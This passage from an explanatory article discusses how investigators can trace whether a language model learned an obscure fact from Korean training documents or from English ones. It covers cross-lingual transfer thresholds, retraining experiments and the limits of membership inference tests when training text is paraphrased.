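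For each language, they then chose the count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. They attributed correct answers below this threshold mainly to transfer from English. The table shows four of the languages:

| Language | Threshold (documents) | Facts recalled below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 169 |
| Korean | 402 | 238 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 209 |

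The 238 Korean facts are a fifth of those tested, but a "low-frequency" fact isn't necessarily absent. It could appear in 401 documents and still fall below the Korean threshold, and a model can learn a fact from far fewer. The threshold is high partly because of how the researchers chose it. It classified 80 percent of the Korean facts correctly, and 238 of the roughly 240 errors were facts that the model recalled from below the threshold. The researchers' choice therefore left out many recalled facts but avoided nearly all errors of the other kind, in which the model fails to recall a fact above the threshold.

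The recalled low-frequency facts were also concentrated in categories with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, so some were probably guesses. The model's internal representations are better evidence for transfer, because they were closer to their English versions for the recalled facts than for the low-frequency facts the model got wrong. But this could also happen if the model understood some Korean questions better than others. The researchers acknowledge that finding the cause would require changing the training data.

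The same problems apply to Dolmoe Precision, which an English trade magazine might have called "Stone Hill Precision". For their deletion experiment, Oji and colleagues searched for two Persian forms of Einstein's name and five of the word for physics, which made ten combinations for a single fact.

Indirect mentions are harder to find because the fact may be split across several pages. One English page could mention that Dolmoe Precision is beside Gimje station, and another that the factory beside the station makes accordion reeds. Oji and colleagues' model probably learned some Persian facts in a similar way.

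The experiment also shows how often a model can answer correctly without having learned the fact in the test language. A model trained only on Persian answered 32.8 percent of English questions correctly when choosing from five closely related options, and 40.0 percent when the wrong options were less carefully chosen. An open-ended question about Dolmoe Precision is harder to answer by guessing, and the investigator can check for lucky guesses by asking about several hundred invented companies with similar names. If the model never answers "accordion reeds" for those companies, its correct answer about Dolmoe Precision is unlikely to be luck.

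Failing to find an English source is stronger evidence that a model transferred a fact from another language when transfer is common compared with failed searches. Suppose investigators test a model in English on one fact about each of 1,000 obscure companies, and find those facts only on Korean pages. They missed an English source for 100 of the companies, and the model learned half of those facts from it. For the other 900, the model transfers 5 percent of the facts from Korean and correctly guesses another 1 percent. It therefore gives 50 correct answers from missed English pages, 45 from transfer and 9 from guessing, so transfer explains about 43 percent of its correct answers. If the investigators had missed an English source for only 20 companies, transfer would explain about 71 percent.

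These numbers are invented, but the controlled experiments suggest that transfer is rare for obscure facts. So if a correct English answer seems to come from four Korean documents, that is a good reason to search the English text again.

### Removing the documents or adding new ones

To find out whether the model needed the Korean documents, a developer can train it again without them, removing all four at once along with anything else that names the company. They should also train a control model on data that includes these documents but leaves out a similar number of unrelated Korean ones. Training is partly random, so it would be better to repeat both runs several times.

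This takes a lot of computation. Oji and colleagues trained five versions of a 572-million-parameter model on a total of about 330 billion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training OLMo-7B once on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 60 times as much as all five runs combined. Developers can reduce the computation per fact by testing many facts at once, as Oji and colleagues did with 500, but nobody would retrain a large commercial model to trace a single fact.

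Removal also depends on how thorough the earlier searches were. If the model still answers correctly, it might not have needed the four documents, or the investigator might have missed a fifth. If it fails while the control models succeed, that is good evidence that it needed at least some of the four.

Adding documents takes much less computation. The investigator can invent a second company with a different product, write four similar Korean documents about it, briefly train the existing model on them, and then ask about the company in English. A correct answer would show that the model can carry such a fact from Korean to English, but not that it did so for Dolmoe Precision. The result is harder to interpret if the model answers wrongly, because a few documents at the end of training may affect it differently than the same documents would in the middle. Rerunning an earlier stretch of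 training with the new documents included would be a fairer test, but would take more computation.

### Testing whether a model trained on a text

Outsiders who can't search the training data sometimes use a membership inference test, which uses a model's behavior to estimate whether it trained on a particular text. Many of these tests check whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability.

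Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, studied what happens if a developer paraphrases the text before training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on either original documents or paraphrases, and then ran the tests with the originals. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for Wikipedia with LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added parameters:

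| Text used for fine-tuning | Average of eight tests | Most successful test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrased | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased, without names, numbers, dates or document structure | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The most successful test detected 16.4 percent of the original training texts but only 7.3 percent after they were paraphrased, with the threshold set to falsely flag 1 percent of texts outside the training data.

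On average, the models fine-tuned on paraphrases answered questions about the material at least as well as those fine-tuned on the originals. A panel of language models scored them 52.8 and 49.5, respectively. The model without any fine-tuning was only a few points behind, so these scores are a loose measure of what the others had learned. Paraphrasing also didn't remove the signal completely, as the AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters. But fine-tuning is a favorable setting for these tests, which mostly fail on pretraining data because a model typically sees it only once.

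A low score after paraphrasing is correct in the sense that the model never trained on the original wording, but a claim about provenance usually concerns the content. Suppose Dolmoe Precision had printed an English brochure, and the newspaper profile was a loose translation of it. A membership test on the brochure could easily come out negative even if the model had learned everything in it from the newspaper. Ertan and colleagues didn't test translations, but a Korean translation shares even fewer words with an English original than a paraphrase does.

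A positive result would also leave the main question open. If a test suggested that the model had trained on the directory entry, the investigator would learn nothing that a search of the corpus had not already shown.

### What the investigator can say

The justified conclusion depends on how far the investigator gets:

| Result | What it justifies saying |
|---|---|
| The searches find the Korean documents and no English source | The training data states the fact in Korean, and a search under the listed names found no English statement of it. |
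| The directory entry has more influence than a copy that names another company | The finished model's answer is sensitive to the link between this company and its product in the Korean text. |
| The model learns about a second company from Korean documents and answers in English | This model can transfer a fact of this kind from Korean to English. |
| Models retrained without the documents fail, and the control models succeed | The model needed at least some of these documents to answer in English. |
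| Models retrained without the documents still answer correctly | The documents weren't necessary. The model has another source or can work out the answer. |
| A membership test on one document is positive | The model probably trained on that document or on text very close to it. |

Without retraining the model, the investigator can call the Korean documents the most likely source found so far, but only after ruling out a lucky guess and thoroughly searching the English training text.
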